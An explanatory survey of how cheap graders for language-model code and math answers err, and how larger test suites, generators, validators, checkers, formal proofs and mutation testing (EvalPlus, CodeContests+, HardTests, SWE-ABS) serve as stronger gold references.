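# Strengthened test suites and formal checkers as gold references for code and math graders

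## Cheap graders, their two kinds of error, and what a stronger reference can show

A grader is an automatic check that takes little compute and marks a language model's program or mathematical answer as correct or incorrect. For programs, the grader is usually a short suite of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with a stored value. For mathematics, it is usually an answer matcher, which compares the model's final answer with an answer key. Many papers call either kind a verifier. Most published scores for coding and mathematics come from graders like these, and the graders make mistakes. OpenAI's audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken, partly because some tests reject correct work and others accept incomplete work. Yao, Wang and colleagues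 (2026), in *TESTJACK*, re-examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five programming benchmarks and showed that about a third were incorrect.

A gold reference is a slower, more reliable check that marks the same submissions again to measure how often a grader errs. It may be a much larger test suite or a comparison with a reference solution, which is a program that the auditors take to be correct. It may also be a logic solver or a proof assistant, which is software that checks formally written proofs step by step. Despite its name, a gold reference can still be wrong. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, compared deliberately faulty graders with stricter versions of the same graders and treated the strict versions as stand-ins for true correctness. When a strict version made no errors, Ray claimed zero errors only on the generated cases.

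### How the graders work

If the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, the test suite might contain two tests: input [3, 7, 2] with expected output 7, and input [5] with expected output 5. The grader runs the submission on both inputs and accepts it if both outputs match. Contest problems work the same way on a larger scale, with hidden tests and a time limit. Suites for short exercises can have very few tests. MBPP, a widely used collection of small Python tasks, has about three per task, according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026).

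Suppose a submission loops through the list and tracks the largest number so far, but starts that value at zero. It passes both tests, yet on [-4, -1] it returns 0, which is not in the list.

Repository tasks ask for a repair to existing software. The benchmark SWE-bench takes its tasks from issues that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes its grader. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and edits the code. The grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the developers' own fix (the gold patch) is applied. The second group passes both before and after that fix, and is there to catch repairs that break something else. A submission succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

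The developers wrote the tests in the first group to check their own change, which can make the tests too narrow. In one example from OpenAI, the issue is that the software ignores an argument called `copy`. The developers decided to retire the argument, and their test passes only if the software gives a warning whose exact wording they settled in a discussion the model cannot see. A patch that made the argument work would be a sensible fix for the issue, but it would fail the test.

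An answer matcher extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form, and tests whether it equals the key, by comparing text, allowing a small numerical tolerance or using computer algebra. Putting answers into a standard form causes a good deal of trouble, since "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grader errors and found that answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, whereas test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs. A matcher holds one written form of the right answer, so it can miss a correct answer written differently, but a wrong answer seldom matches by luck. A test suite checks a program's behaviour at only a few points, so a program that fails elsewhere can still pass. The tendency has exceptions, as the `copy` test shows, and Gupta and Joshi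 trace the direction of the error to what a check examines and who wrote it.

Reinforcement learning now uses these verdicts as rewards. The model writes several responses to a task, the grader scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. A fixed test suite runs the same inputs every time, so a wrong program that passes once will always pass, and the error does not average out over training as random noise would.

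### Two errors, and two rates with one name

A false positive is a wrong submission that the grader accepts, such as the function that starts at zero. A false negative is a correct submission that the grader rejects, such as the sensible `copy` patch. Both definitions require deciding what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a right final answer that rests on faulty reasoning. If the designers wanted valid reasoning, the accepted submission is a false positive, even though the matcher correctly compared its final answer with the reference answer.

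Suppose that models produce 1,000 submissions, of which 600 are correct, and that the grader returns these verdicts:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong submissions | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is 30/600, or 5%. The false positive rate, the share of wrong submissions that the grader accepts, is 80/400, or 20%. Leaderboard readers probably care more about the share of accepted submissions that are wrong, which is 80/650, or 12.3%. This share is one minus the grader's precision.

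Papers use "false positive rate" for both of the last two quantities. Ray divides by all wrong submissions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, a large dataset of contest problems, has a column headed "False Positive (FP) Rate". Its figures come from reading one accepted solution for each of 50 problems that a model had solved. Nobody checked the rejected solutions, so the column gives the share of accepted submissions that are wrong. Yao and colleagues also audited only attempts that had passed, so their figure is of the same kind.

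The two rates can lie very far apart, because only one of them depends on how good the submissions are. Write *p* for the share of submissions that are correct, *a* for the false positive rate and *b* for the false negative rate. Then

wrong share of accepted = *a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*p*].

With *a* at 20% and *b* at 5%, as in the table, a weak model that is right 10% of the time has a wrong share of 65%. A strong model that is right 90% of the time has a wrong share of 2.3%. The grader is the same in both cases. A low wrong share on some benchmark may therefore reflect a strong model and say little about the tests. (The calculation also assumes that *a* stays fixed. It may well not, if stronger models make subtler mistakes that slip through more easily.)

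Suppose an auditor applies a gold reference to the 650 accepted submissions and catches 60 of the 80 wrong ones. The auditor reports that 9.2% (60/650) are wrong, when the true share is 12.3%. The reported figure is a lower bound because the other 20 pass both the grader and the gold reference, and so are still counted as correct. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls its tally of wrong programs among accepted contest entries a "floor".

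The auditor cannot compute the false positive rate without knowing how many of the 350 rejected submissions were wrong. Assuming that all of them were gives 60/410, or 14.6%, below the true 20%. The corrected score is also off. The grader reported that 65% of submissions were correct, and removing the 60 false positives that the audit found lowers this to 59%, below the true 60%. The corrected score is too low even though the audit missed a quarter of the false positives, because the audit covered only accepted submissions and so did not add back the 30 correct ones that the grader rejected.

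The lower bound holds only if every submission the gold reference rejects is actually wrong. If the reference also failed 40 of the 570 correct submissions in the accepted pile, the auditor would report 100/650, or 15.4%, and overstate the share of accepted submissions that are wrong. When Zhang trained models on MBPP, a larger test suite flagged some of the rewarded programs, but Zhang could confirm only 47.57% of those as wrong.

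### Refuting and certifying

A single failing test is enough to refute a program, but a program can pass many tests and still be wrong. The function that starts at zero fails on [-4, -1], yet it would pass a thousand tests that used only lists of positive numbers.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that he allowed an exception for functions with finitely many possible inputs, which can be proved correct by trying every input. This is practical only when there are few inputs. A function of one byte has 256 inputs, which a machine can test almost instantly. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The largest-number function accepts lists of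 any length, so it has infinitely many possible inputs and no finite test suite can certify it.

Formal proof has the opposite strengths. A proof that the function returns the largest element of every non-empty list covers all the inputs at once, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check each step mechanically. But the proof certifies only the formal statement, which may not mean the same as the original problem, as Gupta and Joshi point out. A failed search for a proof does not refute the claim, because the claim may be true and the prover too weak or out of time. To refute it formally, someone has to prove its negation or produce a counterexample, which for a program is a failing test.

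This asymmetry determines which errors each kind of gold reference can find. Extra tests are good at exposing false positives, because they can reveal bugs in programs the grader accepted. They are poor at exposing false negatives, because showing that a rejected program was correct takes a proof, an exhaustive check or a person's judgement. Proofs are well suited to identifying correct answers that a matcher has rejected. For example, a proof assistant can establish that one half equals 0.5, which conclusively overturns the rejection.

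It also means that a gold reference often leaves a submission undecided, and the result depends on how the auditor counts the undecided cases. In the audit of the 650, extra tests refuted 60 and certified none. Of the 590 left undecided, 570 were correct and 20 were wrong. The auditor counted all 590 as correct, so the figure came out too low. An auditor who relied on proofs and counted every unproved answer as wrong would get a figure that was too high, perhaps by a great deal.

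### Where the expected output comes from

A failing test refutes a program only if the test itself is right, and either its input or its expected output can be wrong. The input has to be legal. If the task had promised that all numbers in the list are positive, the function that starts at zero would be correct, and failing on [-4, -1] would not count against it. An input validator, which checks inputs against the constraints in the problem statement, can catch illegal inputs.

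Expected outputs are harder to produce than inputs. A few lines of code can generate a million random lists, but a person or program must supply the right answer for each. Whatever supplies it is called a test oracle. The standard account, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the test oracle problem as the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to decide. Producing the expected output is trivial when the task is to find the largest number in a list, but for a hard contest problem it means solving the problem.

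A language model can write the tests, including the expected outputs, from the task description. Yao and colleagues observe that this brings back the oracle problem, because the model may write a wrong expected output, so a failed test does not show that the submission is wrong. Differential testing instead runs the reference solution and the submission on the same inputs and examines every difference. This supplies an expected output for any input the reference solution can handle. But a reference solution settles many details that the task left open, such as the exact text of an error message, and a test that copies those details will reject correct programs that differ on them.

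Yao and colleagues describe the situation with three nested sets: the behaviour that the original tests check lies inside the behaviour that the task requires, which lies inside the behaviour of the reference solution. False positives go wrong in the gap between the first set and the second. Tests that probe the gap between the second and the third punish harmless differences. (All of this assumes that the reference solution is correct. If it has a bug, the oracle has the same bug.)

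A witness test is a replayable test that the reference solution passes and the audited submission fails. Yao and colleagues add the condition that it must check something the task requires, which keeps it out of the outer gap. For the largest-number function, the input [-4, -1] with the expected output -1 meets all the conditions because the task requires the largest number, a sound reference solution returns -1, and the faulty function returns 0. Anyone who doubts the refutation can check it by running the test again.

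The reference solution is also a positive control, a known-correct submission that any new test must accept. A single control offers little protection, especially if the test's author was looking at that same program when writing the test. Correct programs by other people are more informative. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports the results of running each CodeContests problem's tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Of the 122 problems with Python 3 solutions, 35 had listed solutions that failed. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs for the same input. For others, the dataset's builders had created new inputs by altering old ones, and some of the new inputs were invalid, such as a zero where the problem requires a positive integer.

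When a control fails a test, someone has to check whether the fault is in the test or in the supposedly correct program. A pass shows only that the test accepts that particular program. Another correct program that prints a different permitted answer can still fail the same test, so it helps to collect controls that solve the problem in different ways.

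## Adding test inputs to a thin suite

The most direct way to build a gold reference for a thin test suite is to run more tests. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python tasks, came with an average of 9.6 tests per task. One task asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a function that passed every HumanEval test for this task, but it turned the sorted result into a set, which does not preserve order. The usual version of Python places whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], the 8 has remainder 0 and comes out first when it should be last.

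Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, exposed this bug with EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to an existing benchmark. They used it to build HumanEval+, which has an average of 764.1 tests per task, about 80 times as many as HumanEval.

### How EvalPlus builds a larger suite

EvalPlus starts by having ChatGPT write about 30 seed inputs for each task. It uses three prompts, each containing the reference solution, some of the existing test inputs and an instruction to come up with interesting new ones. A language model is useful here because it can write inputs that meet conditions random generation would almost never satisfy, such as a string having to be a palindrome, but it is too slow and expensive to write hundreds of inputs for every task.

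A cheaper program therefore makes the rest by type-aware mutation. It picks an input from the pool at random and alters it according to its data type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, and it removes, repeats or replaces part of a string. In a list it can repeat or delete an item, or alter the item by the rule for that item's own type, so [6, 8, 1] might become [6, 8, 1, 1] or [6, 9, 1]. Each legal result joins the pool, and later alterations build on it. EvalPlus makes 1,000 new inputs per task this way, within an hour. (Mutation testing, which alters programs instead of inputs, is a different technique.)

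An input can have the right type and still be illegal, so Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks. A contract is a line of code such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus throws away any input that violates it.

EvalPlus runs the reference solution on every new input to get the expected output. To check the reference solutions, Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and compared their versions with the originals. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on corner cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the solutions with faulty logic, a date checker, was missing a pair of brackets. Because Python groups "and" before "or", it applied a 30-day limit to every month and rejected 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's tests had caught the mistake.

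Running 764 tests on every submission takes time, so EvalPlus can also reduce the suite. It looks for a small set of tests that together run the same branches of the reference solution, catch the same artificial bugs, and catch the same wrong programs by language models as the full suite. It builds this set by repeatedly picking the test that adds the most. When Liu and colleagues evaluated a model on the reduced suite, they left that model's own programs out of the selection. Using all three criteria left about 16 tests per task. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this small suite, against 76.2% on the full one and 88.4% on the original HumanEval. Other models' wrong programs were a much better guide to the useful tests than code coverage was, since GPT-4 scored 78.7% when tests were selected by wrong programs alone and 86.0% when they were selected by branches alone.

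### What the larger suites found

Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both suites, and nearly all the scores fell. The largest relative fall in the score for a single answer per task was 23.1%, for InCoder-6.7B, a weak model that went from 15.9% to 12.2%. Some rankings also changed. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT tied at 73.2% on HumanEval, with Phind-CodeLlama just behind at 71.3%, but both open models scored higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval+.

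Converting the published percentages back into numbers of tasks allows an estimate of HumanEval's error rates. The table treats HumanEval+ as the ground truth and uses one program per task from each model.

| Model | Accepted by HumanEval | Accepted by HumanEval+ | Wrong share of accepted submissions | False positive rate of HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 14% | 51% (20 of 39) |
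| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13% | 27% (16 of 60) |
| StarCoder | 56 | 48 | 14% | 7% (8 of 116) |
| InCoder-6.7B | 26 | 20 | 23% | 4% (6 of 144) |

HumanEval's tests caught nearly all of InCoder's wrong programs but only about half of GPT-4's. If this is because stronger models make subtler mistakes, a false positive rate measured on weak models is a poor predictor of the rate on stronger ones. The counts are small, though, and Phind-CodeLlama doesn't fit the pattern well, since the tests missed only 13% of its wrong programs.

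The EvalPlus project also enlarged MBPP, the collection of small Python tasks that Zhang used for training. MBPP has an average of 3.1 tests per task, and Zhang counts an average of 105.4 added tests per task in MBPP+. On 313 of the 378 tasks, the original and added sets share no tests. The project's official score requires a program to pass both sets. Running only the added tests can miss errors that the original tests would catch.

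These suites now look less like a gold standard. The project's public issue tracker lists errors in the reference solutions and tests of individual MBPP+ tasks, including one that a user reported in 2026. Zhang, as noted earlier, could confirm errors in fewer than half of the programs that MBPP+ flagged in a training run. The tasks have also become easy. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averages 85.2% across HumanEval, MBPP and their enlarged versions.

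### Why more random inputs are not enough

Suppose that a wrong program fails on a share *q* of the inputs that a random generator produces. The chance that it survives *n* independent random tests is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Survives 3 tests | Survives 105 tests | Survives 764 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 35% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% | 47% |
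| 0.01% | 99.97% | 99% | 93% |

Going from 3 tests to 105, roughly the step from MBPP to MBPP+, makes a big difference for a program that fails on one input in a hundred and almost none for a program that fails on one in ten thousand. A 95% chance of catching a bug takes about 3/*q* tests, which is 300 in the first case and 30,000 in the second. (EvalPlus's inputs are not independent draws, since each grows out of an earlier one, so the formula is only a rough guide to its suites.)

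The value of *q* depends on the generator as well as on the program. The function from the previous section that looks for the largest number but starts at zero fails only when every number in the list is negative. If the generator makes lists of ten numbers drawn uniformly from -1,000 to 1,000, about one list in a thousand is all negative, and the function has a 90% chance of passing 105 tests. With lists of two numbers, one in four is all negative. Someone who suspects the fault can expose it with a single test by writing a list of negative numbers.

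Random inputs almost never expose some faults. For example, contest programs often compare long strings by hashing. They compute a number from each string and treat two strings as equal if their numbers match. With a billion possible numbers, two different random strings match about once in a billion tries. But anyone who can read the program can see how it computes the number and construct two different strings that match. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, automated this attack as part of a system that writes tests against individual contest programs. The attack broke every submission it applied to, which was only about 0.4% of the total.

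Xie and colleagues compared aimed and random inputs, with at most 50 of each per problem, on 26,682 submissions that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had rejected. The site's official suites, which had no such limit, caught 93.6% of these when rerun. The aimed suites, written by five coding agents that saw only the problem statement and one correct solution, came within 1.7 percentage points of that. Random inputs fell 10.9 points short but still caught more than four-fifths of the wrong programs, presumably those that fail on many inputs. Aiming helped by catching some of the rest. The comparison left out programs that were wrong only because they were too slow, which random inputs are often particularly poor at catching.

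### Generators, validators and checkers for contest problems

Contest sites rarely publish their tests, so people who build datasets from contest problems have to make their own. The builders of CodeContests randomly altered existing inputs, stopping at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, the new tests, together with a filter that dropped poorly tested problems from the evaluation sets, cut the share of accepted submissions that were wrong from 62% to 4%. The 4% excludes correct but slow programs, which the paper counts separately. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, cite a figure of 46% for programs that pass the CodeContests tests and are logically correct but too slow for the contest's own tests.

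Blindly altering inputs can also break the rules of the problem. Suppose a problem asks for an order in which to do a list of tasks, some of which must come before others. A legal input has no loops in these requirements, but changing one number can easily create one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% were legal.

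The replacement, CodeContests+, has a language model write a generator for each problem instead of writing the test inputs directly. The generator is a program that takes settings such as the size and kind of input, and the model supplies about 20 commands that run it to cover small inputs, large ones and special cases. A known correct solution then produces the expected outputs. A generator can produce a graph with a million points, which a model could not write out itself. It can also run again with a new random seed to add more tests. Running every command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each one five times gives 98.

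The model also writes an input validator for each problem. When an input breaks a constraint, the validator reports which one, and the model uses the report to correct the generator. According to *AutoCode* (2025), which describes a similar system, the validator mainly reduces false negatives, because correct programs can fail on malformed inputs, and the variety of generated inputs mainly reduces false positives. Validators can also be wrong, so Wang and colleagues check that each one accepts the sample inputs from the problem statement. This catches some validators that are too strict, but not those that omit a constraint.

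Large inputs alone do not catch slow programs. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree to its root, where each connection has a length. A naive program walks from each point back to the root, one step at a time. In a random tree of 100,000 points, a typical walk takes about a dozen steps, and the program finishes after about a million steps. If the tree is a single long chain, the average walk is 50,000 steps and the total is about five billion, which would exceed most time limits. A random generator will practically never produce anything close to a chain, so whoever writes the tests has to request one explicitly.

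HardTests, the dataset that He and colleagues built, combines several kinds of input for this reason. A language model writes ten small inputs directly, plus a generator for random inputs within the allowed ranges. For problems with answers such as "yes" and "no", it instead writes a separate generator for each answer, because random inputs might nearly all lead to the same one. The model also describes several flawed solutions that a contestant might try, such as brute force. It works out where they would fail or run out of time and writes a generator for each case. Up to eight correct human solutions supply the expected outputs, and the dataset keeps a problem's tests only if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

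Many contest problems have more than one correct output. A set of *n* tasks with no ordering requirements has *n*! valid orders, and a grader that stores only one of them rejects the rest. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, allow several answers. These problems need a checker, a program that reads the input and the submission's output and decides whether the output is acceptable. For a task-ordering problem, the checker confirms that every task appears once and that no task comes before one it depends on. For ordinary problems, CodeContests+ uses ready-made checkers that ignore extra spaces or allow small rounding differences. Custom checkers are harder to write, and Wang and colleagues found that the faulty ones mostly reject correct answers.

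### Measured error rates

Most work on contest suites reports a true positive rate, the share of correct submissions that the suite accepts (one minus the false negative rate), and a true negative rate, the share of wrong submissions that it rejects (one minus the false positive rate). Neither rate is enough to judge a suite by itself, since a suite that rejects everything has a perfect true negative rate.

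Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million submissions, labeled "correct" or "incorrect" in the original dataset, on 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions and at least 90% of the incorrect ones, mainly because of illegal inputs and missing checkers. Wang and colleagues give no overall average for CodeContests or CodeContests+, but they count the problems on which the tests accept at least 90% of correct submissions and reject at least 90% of incorrect ones. CodeContests+ has almost twice as many of these problems as CodeContests when it uses 98 tests per problem, and over 80% more when it uses 25, which is a quarter of the number in CodeContests.

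In HardTests, He et al. used different measures, precision and recall (the true positive rate). They submitted programs written by language models to the original contest sites and compared the sites' verdicts with those of their own tests. On average, HardTests improved both precision and recall by about 11 percentage points over earlier tests. Precision depends on how often the model is right, and one of the models they used, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, is weak by current standards, so the gain in precision would probably be smaller with a strong model.

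Shi and colleagues compared several test suites using C++ submissions to 2,000 problems. Half had a single correct output and half needed a special checker. One suite was TACO, for which a language model wrote the inputs directly.

| Suite | Legal inputs | True positive rate, single answer | True negative rate, single answer | True positive rate, special checker | True negative rate, special checker |
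|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.41% | 98.96% | 76.33% | 84.73% | 77.69% |
| HardTests | 97.32% | 98.33% | 79.25% | 86.56% | 75.37% |
| TACO | 81.84% | 96.46% | 83.70% | 82.67% | 85.48% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.66% | 96.02% | 85.72% | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | 100.00% | 95.86% | 96.31% | 96.38% | 96.05% |

Shi and colleagues removed the illegal inputs and supplied improved checkers before they measured the other rates, so CodeContests looks much better here than in its published form. Even with these fixes, CodeContests+ accepted 14% to 16% of the wrong submissions. HardTests did only slightly better than CodeContests on single-answer problems, and on the others it was slightly worse at rejecting wrong programs. These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, who used programs written by language models, but they suggest that the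 gains He and colleagues found may not carry over to every set of submissions.

The last row shows the effect of targeted tests, but may overstate it. CodeHacker looks for submissions that a suite accepts but the official judge rejects, and writes tests to make those programs fail. If the same submissions then counted towards the true negative rate, as the set-up suggests, the 96% partly measures success on programs the system had already seen. Shi and colleagues take the small fall in the true positive rate as a sign that the new tests exposed bugs in programs that contest sites had accepted, but a few faulty tests would have the same effect.

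Rates from different papers are even harder to compare. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), for example, reports a true positive rate of 91.4% and a true negative rate of 87.8%, but it covers three programming languages and takes its correctness labels from CodeContests.

EvolveCoder, built by Ruan and colleagues, has no such rates. It also writes tests against existing programs, but it uses a pool of candidates instead of attacking one at a time. Eight models each write eight solutions to a problem, and the system records which of the 64 pass which tests. It then shows a language model five of the programs and asks for 20 new tests. In one version, the five are the two most successful programs and three that disagree strongly with one another, and the aim is to find tests that fail a program that has done well so far. In the other, the five have nearly identical results, and at least one must pass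 each new test and at least one must fail it. After three rounds, the average suite had grown from about 11 tests to 35, and the share of candidate programs that passed had fallen from 43.80% to 31.22%.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a falling pass rate does not by itself mean better tests. Some correct programs may have failed faulty tests, because the language model writes the expected outputs and no reference solution confirms them. The system's main protection is to delete any test that fewer than 10% of the candidates pass, on the grounds that such a test is probably wrong. This will remove many bad tests, but also correct tests that expose a mistake shared by nearly all the candidates.

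## Mutation testing, which measures a suite by the wrong programs it fails to notice

To measure how many wrong programs a test suite rejects, an auditor needs wrong programs to run it on. Contest sites have archives full of them, but a repair to a software library has only the developers' own fix and whatever patches coding agents happen to have submitted. In mutation testing, the auditor creates wrong programs by making many copies of a correct one and changing one small thing in each, then runs the suite on all of them. Each altered copy is called a mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the auditor has probably found something the suite does not check.

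Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out the idea of mutation testing in 1978. The method assumes that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real bugs look like small changes to a correct program. It also assumes that tests good enough to catch simple faults will catch most complex ones. It needs this second assumption because a program can go wrong in too many complicated ways for anyone to make a mutant for each.

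### A worked example

Here is a correct version of the function that returns the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

In Python, `xs[0]` is the first item, `xs[-1]` is the last, `xs[1:]` is everything after the first, and `max(xs[0], 0)` is the larger of the first item and zero. Suppose the suite has the two tests from the first section, [3, 7, 2] with expected output 7 and [5] with expected output 5. The table shows ten mutants.

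| Original code | Mutant | Output for [3, 7, 2] | Output for [5] | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `best = xs[0]` | `best = max(xs[0], 0)` | 7 | 5 | Survives |
| `best = xs[0]` | `best = xs[-1]` | 7 | 5 | Survives |
| `xs[1:]` | `xs[1:-1]` | 7 | 5 | Survives |
| `xs[1:]` | `xs[2:]` | 3 | 5 | Killed |
| `x > best` | `x < best` | 2 | 5 | Killed |
| `x > best` | `x == best` | 3 | 5 | Killed |
| `x > best` | `x != best` | 2 | 5 | Killed |
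| `x > best` | `x >= best` | 7 | 5 | Survives (equivalent) |
| `return best` | `return None` | None | None | Killed |
| `return best` | `return x` | 2 | Error | Killed |

The mutant with `>=` differs from the original only when it meets a number equal to the largest so far, and then it replaces that number with an equal one. Its output is always right, so no test can kill it. This is an equivalent mutant, and the mutation score leaves it out:

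mutation score = killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 6 / (10 − 1) = 67%.

If the auditor failed to notice that the mutant was equivalent, the score would be 6/10, and even a perfect suite could not reach 100%.

The other three survivors show which tests are missing. The one with `max(xs[0], 0)` can never return a negative number, the same fault as in the first section's function, and the input [-4, -1] kills it. That input also kills the mutant that skips the last item, because the mutant returns -4 instead of -1. The score is then 8/9. The remaining survivor starts from the last item and skips the first in any list of two or more items, so it fails on such a list when the largest number comes first and appears only once. For [9, 4], it returns 4 instead of 9. Adding these two inputs to the original two tests raises the suite's score to 9/9.

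A mutation score is one minus the false positive rate, measured on mutants instead of real wrong submissions. A suite that rejects all nine of these mutants could still accept a function that ignores everything after the hundredth item, because none of the mutants has that fault.

Equivalent mutants are the main practical difficulty. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically on every input, so a person or a language model usually has to judge each surviving mutant. A larger test suite can settle some cases. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) takes mutants that survive the original HumanEval and MBPP tests and runs them on the larger EvalPlus suites. A mutant that fails there isn't equivalent, assuming the failing test is sound.

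### Running a line without checking its result

Programmers more often judge a suite by its line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run. The single input [3, 7, 2] runs every line of `largest` and makes the condition true once and false once. Coverage is therefore 100%, although the two-test suite misses a third of the mutants that tests could kill. If someone deleted the expected outputs, coverage would still be 100%, but the suite would kill only the mutant that crashes on [5], for a score of 1/9.

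*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that some real test suites had 100% coverage but a mutation score of only 4%.

The easiest way to expose weak tests is to run them on a program that is obviously wrong. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProgramBench*, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild existing software from its executable file and documentation. A coding agent wrote the tests, which ran 79.7% of the lines on average across 100 of the projects. But a test can run many lines and still accept almost any program if it checks only that the program exits without an error. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a trivially incorrect dummy program on each task's tests. It passed 18.5% of them on average when the agent worked without quality checks, and 3.7% when a separate tool flagged weak checks for the agent to revise. They deleted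 the tests that the dummy still passed. The dummy is about the crudest mutant possible, so a test that rejects it may still miss subtler errors. It does avoid the problem of equivalence, because it is clearly incorrect.

### Mutants written by language models

Traditional tools make mutants by applying fixed rules, called operators, such as swapping `==` and `!=`, replacing "and" with "or", changing a number, or making a function return nothing. Coding agents often go wrong in less mechanical ways. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, give an example from the web framework Django. Its `escape` function converts special characters into codes, and its `urlize` function converts the codes back before it processes web addresses. The developers changed the format of the codes and updated both functions. An agent updated only `escape`, and its patch passed because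 the developers' tests never checked the two functions together.

Language models can write plausible wrong fixes of this kind. Li and colleagues compared model-written mutants with operator-made ones on SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers vetted. For each task, they tried 32 operators up to ten times each on the code around the gold patch. They also had GPT-5-mini write ten altered versions of the patch. After they filtered out duplicates and apparent equivalents, operator-made mutants survived the developers' tests on 50 tasks and model-written mutants on 380.

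The comparison was not quite fair, because GPT-5-mini could read the tests and was told to write mutants likely to pass them, whereas the rule-based operators did not use the tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* can separate the effect of using a model from the effect of seeing the tests, because it compares mutants a model wrote with the tests in view, mutants a model wrote without them, and mutants from a traditional tool.

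A suite's detection rate depends heavily on where the mutants come from. In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,636 mutants from 800 software tasks to grade test suites written by language models. The suites detected an average of 71.04% of mutants made by conventional methods, but only 39.81% of those designed by a coding agent. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 36.15% on the benchmark.

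*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its ten model configurations wrote suites that killed between 90.2% and 96.2% of mutants, while human-written suites killed 88.3%. But those mutants came from Cosmic Ray, a traditional tool that applies mutation operators, and the programs were single Python classes, not whole repositories. The two results are compatible if model-written tests are good at catching simple slips but much worse at catching convincing wrong solutions. Accepted patches from coding agents are more likely to contain the second kind of fault, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for auditing them.

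### SWE-ABS

A surviving mutant is also a target for a new test. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses such mutants to strengthen the test suites of SWE-bench Verified. Its system has two stages, both using GPT-5.

The first stage looks for relevant code that no test runs. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, and writes an initial set of tests. It then reviews them and loosens checks that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Program slicing then picks out the lines of code connected with the patch. The slicer starts from the lines that the patch modifies and traces values forward to the lines that use them and backward to the lines that produced them. It stays within the same function or class, because tracing values through a whole library would take too much computation. If the tests never run some of the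 lines the slicer finds, GPT-5 writes more tests to reach them.

The second stage looks for behaviour that the tests run but do not check. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants of the gold patch per task. Each mutant should pass the existing tests, get something wrong that matters to the issue, and come with an explanation of the fault. One task concerned a file reader in the astronomy library Astropy that was supposed to accept "NO", the marker for missing data, in any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It survived because the tests used only the first two spellings, and a test of "No" kills it.

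Sometimes a mutant is actually correct. On a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5 described a fault in the handling of grid lines, but its patch differed from the gold patch only in lacking a comment. SWE-ABS therefore uses the majority of three language-model judgements to decide whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the gold patch. On 100 mutants that Yu and colleagues also labeled by hand, the automatic judgement on equivalence agreed with theirs 98% of the time.

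When a wrong mutant passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a new test that the mutant fails and the gold patch passes. When an equivalent mutant fails a test, that test must be too strict, so GPT-5 loosens it.

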